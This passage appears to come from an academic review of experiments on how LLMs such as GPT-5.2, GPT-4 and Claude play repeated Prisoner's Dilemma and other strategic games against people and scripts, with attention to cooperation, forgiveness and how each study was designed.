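Each participant played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, with a new partner or a freshly reset GPT-5.2 each time. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Joint cooperation earned each player 30 points and joint defection 17. If only one player defected, that player got 37 points and the other got none. The researchers paid each participant £5, plus 8 pence for every point earned in one randomly chosen game. In that game, a round of joint cooperation was worth £1.04 more than a round of joint defection, compared with 3 pence more in the GPT-4 experiment.

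Participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a person. Some could chat freely with their partner, either once before each game or before every round.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
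| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One conversation before the game raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the later conversations had little lost cooperation to restore, because GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in about 90% or more of games in every group. When cooperation broke down in the games without chat, the participant defected first in 99.6% of cases.

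When players could chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The gap was of borderline significance (P = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, so Anwar and Georgalos rightly conclude only that cooperation with the AI was no lower. Earlier researchers had reported a "machine penalty", a tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people, but no sign of it appeared here when players could chat. The experiment cannot show whether the penalty exists without chat, because no human pairs played without it.

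Two features of the design weaken the comparison between partners. The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 took part in Lancaster, while the human pairs and the group without chat took part in Birmingham. Human pairs also had 40 seconds to talk before each round, while people talking to GPT-5.2 had 120 seconds to allow for delays in the model's replies. The change of city might explain the 8-point difference between partners, but the 35-point effect of conversation is too large for that.

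Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best fit each group's choices. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Against GPT-5.2, it was unconditional cooperation, at an estimated 40%. This difference is somewhat uncertain because the two strategies lead to the same choices until someone defects, and only 16% of the rounds against GPT-5.2 in this condition came after a defection.

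### Was GPT-5.2 unforgiving?

Anwar and Georgalos also report that GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did, and call this "consistent with the unforgiving behaviour documented by Akata et al." Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and usually kept defecting until the game ended.

A player can punish for a long time and still be willing to forgive, however. The script that GPT-4 would not forgive went straight back to cooperating after defecting, but many of GPT-5.2's partners did not. Unconditional defection best described 40% of the participants who played without chat. A tit-for-tat player would also keep defecting against such a partner, and would resume cooperating as soon as the partner did. Tit-for-tat best fits GPT-5.2's play in that group, with an estimated share of 90%, against 7.5% for grim trigger, the pattern GPT-4 showed. Nearly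 half of the rounds in that group followed a defection, so this estimate is based on more relevant data than those for the groups that chatted.

The chat records also suggest that GPT-5.2 is a good deal more lenient right after a defection than GPT-4 was, at least when it can talk to its partner. Anwar and Georgalos report that "participants" carried out only half of their threats to punish, but this figure combines people with GPT-5.2, which made nearly all the threats. In the group that chatted before every round, about 544 of the 558 messages containing a threat came from the model. The 50% figure covers 108 cases in which the partner had just defected, and people made at most 14 of those threats. GPT-5.2 must therefore have carried out between 43% and 57% of its own threats in these cases and cooperated in the rest.

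### What people expect of an LLM

Other experiments examine how people approach an LLM, though they do not test Akata and colleagues' results. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a "beauty contest" in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If all three reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they all choose zero.

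The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The average fell mainly because more of them chose zero against the models. Students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks accounted for most of the shift. Those who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. They were mistaken, since both models chose 50, but this did not hurt their results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Every student faced the models after playing the human version, so some of the drop may come from having more time to think about the game.

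Expectations like these may have affected play against GPT-4 too, but Akata and colleagues asked for the guess only after each game, so their data cannot show whether players' beliefs influenced their play or resulted from it. *When Trust Collides* (2025) varied the belief directly. Thirty people each played three 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma games in person and were told a different identity for their partner each time. Anwar and Georgalos describe play in that experiment as broadly cooperative. They also cite another experiment on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an LLM partner, by Orland, Takemoto and Külpmann (2026).

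### Forgiveness in newer models

Pal and colleagues tested newer models without human partners. They described the result of the previous round to each model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible result, rather than recording whole games. The answers give a rule for how the model responds to each result, which can be used to work out how it would play with a new partner.

The table applies these rules to the partner that defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on. It assumes the model cooperates in round 1, as all five models did in most or all trials. The last column is a calculation from Pal and colleagues' figures, not the result of a game they ran.

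| Model | Cooperated after the partner alone defected | Cooperated after the model alone defected | Expected play against the partner that defects once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Retaliates once, cooperates from round 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Almost always cooperates again by round 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 27 of 50 | Cooperates again by round 5 in about 90% of games |
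| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | Defects to the end in about 85% of games |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Defects to the end |

On these figures, GPT-4o would play as GPT-4 did, Gemini 2.5 Pro would play almost the same way, and the other three models would forgive. Forgiving also worked well when Pal and colleagues played the models' rules against one another. Claude's rule, which forgives, came first under 12 of the 15 sets of conditions.

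The calculation depends on the models seeing only one past round, whereas GPT-4 saw the whole history. This difference can matter, because when Pal and colleagues showed the models two past rounds, Claude defected even after a round of joint cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

Pal and colleagues also ran full ten-round games between the models. When the models knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout, except that GPT-5 defected in round 10. Like GPT-4, most of its successors thus did not change course at the end of the game. Pal and colleagues report, from the article's supplement, that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a small chance of the game ending. GPT-4o and the other newer models kept cooperating when Pal and colleagues mentioned such a chance. GPT-4's result is compatible with Anwar and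 Georgalos's description of it as unresponsive to that probability, since it defected whatever the number was.

Affonso's study is much larger, with 38 games and about 827,000 decisions. In the games that test cooperation, the rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as scripts, while the nine most capable, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripts. This difference hardly affects the extremes, because GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did, but it makes the ranking in between less reliable. Affonso names the developer as the best predictor of cooperation. This fits Anthropic's larger models, which all fall between 69% and 72%, much better than OpenAI's, which range from 1.5% to 54%.

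Affonso measures forgiveness as the chance that a model cooperates right after its opponent defects. Hardly any model forgives by this measure, with rates of 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso calls the Gemini models "grudge-holders" that resemble grim trigger. But tit-for-tat would score zero on the same measure, although it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. The low rates therefore show that newer models retaliate promptly, but not whether they would go on punishing a partner who had returned to cooperation, as GPT-4 strikingly did.

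The two studies also disagree about Llama 3.3 70B. Pal and colleagues found that it was the most generous of their five models after being exploited, and that it always cooperated after joint cooperation. In Affonso's data, it cooperated in only 14% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 22% after its opponent had defected. Affonso pooled ten different games, showed the full history and used a higher temperature, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. GPT-4's unforgiving play therefore appears in only some newer models, and results for a single model can depend on how the researcher sets up the game.

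### Turn-taking and social chain-of-thought

There is much less evidence on turn-taking. Affonso found that models differed little in coordination, with rates between 62% and 85%. Those rates pool six games, including two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, the stag hunt (in which players gain most by both choosing the riskier option) and matching pennies (in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching). A model could score well without ever alternating. Pal and colleagues, like Anwar and Georgalos, studied only the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is therefore unclear whether newer models still fail to take turns, although Affonso's public data include Battle of the Sexes games against scripted partners and might contain the answer.

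None of these studies retested SCoT with human partners. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* reimplemented it for play by AI agents. Anwar and Georgalos kept GPT-5.2's standing instructions the same and varied the conversation.

A retest might find that SCoT helps less, because newer models may not need the intermediate step it gave GPT-4. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, works through a problem before it answers, so it can predict its partner's move without a separate prompt. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that recent models do this in competitive games, since beating a patterned opponent at rock-paper-scissors requires a player to predict the next move and act on the prediction. To take turns, a player must also accept the smaller reward in every other round.

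Pal and colleagues' results also give a reason to compare SCoT with simpler prompt changes. Adding the sentence "Think about fair outcomes" moved all five models towards forgiving strategies, and adding "Maximize your own number of points" made three of them defect almost constantly. So an experiment with people would need a group whose AI partner received a sentence about fairness, to show whether predicting the other player adds anything.
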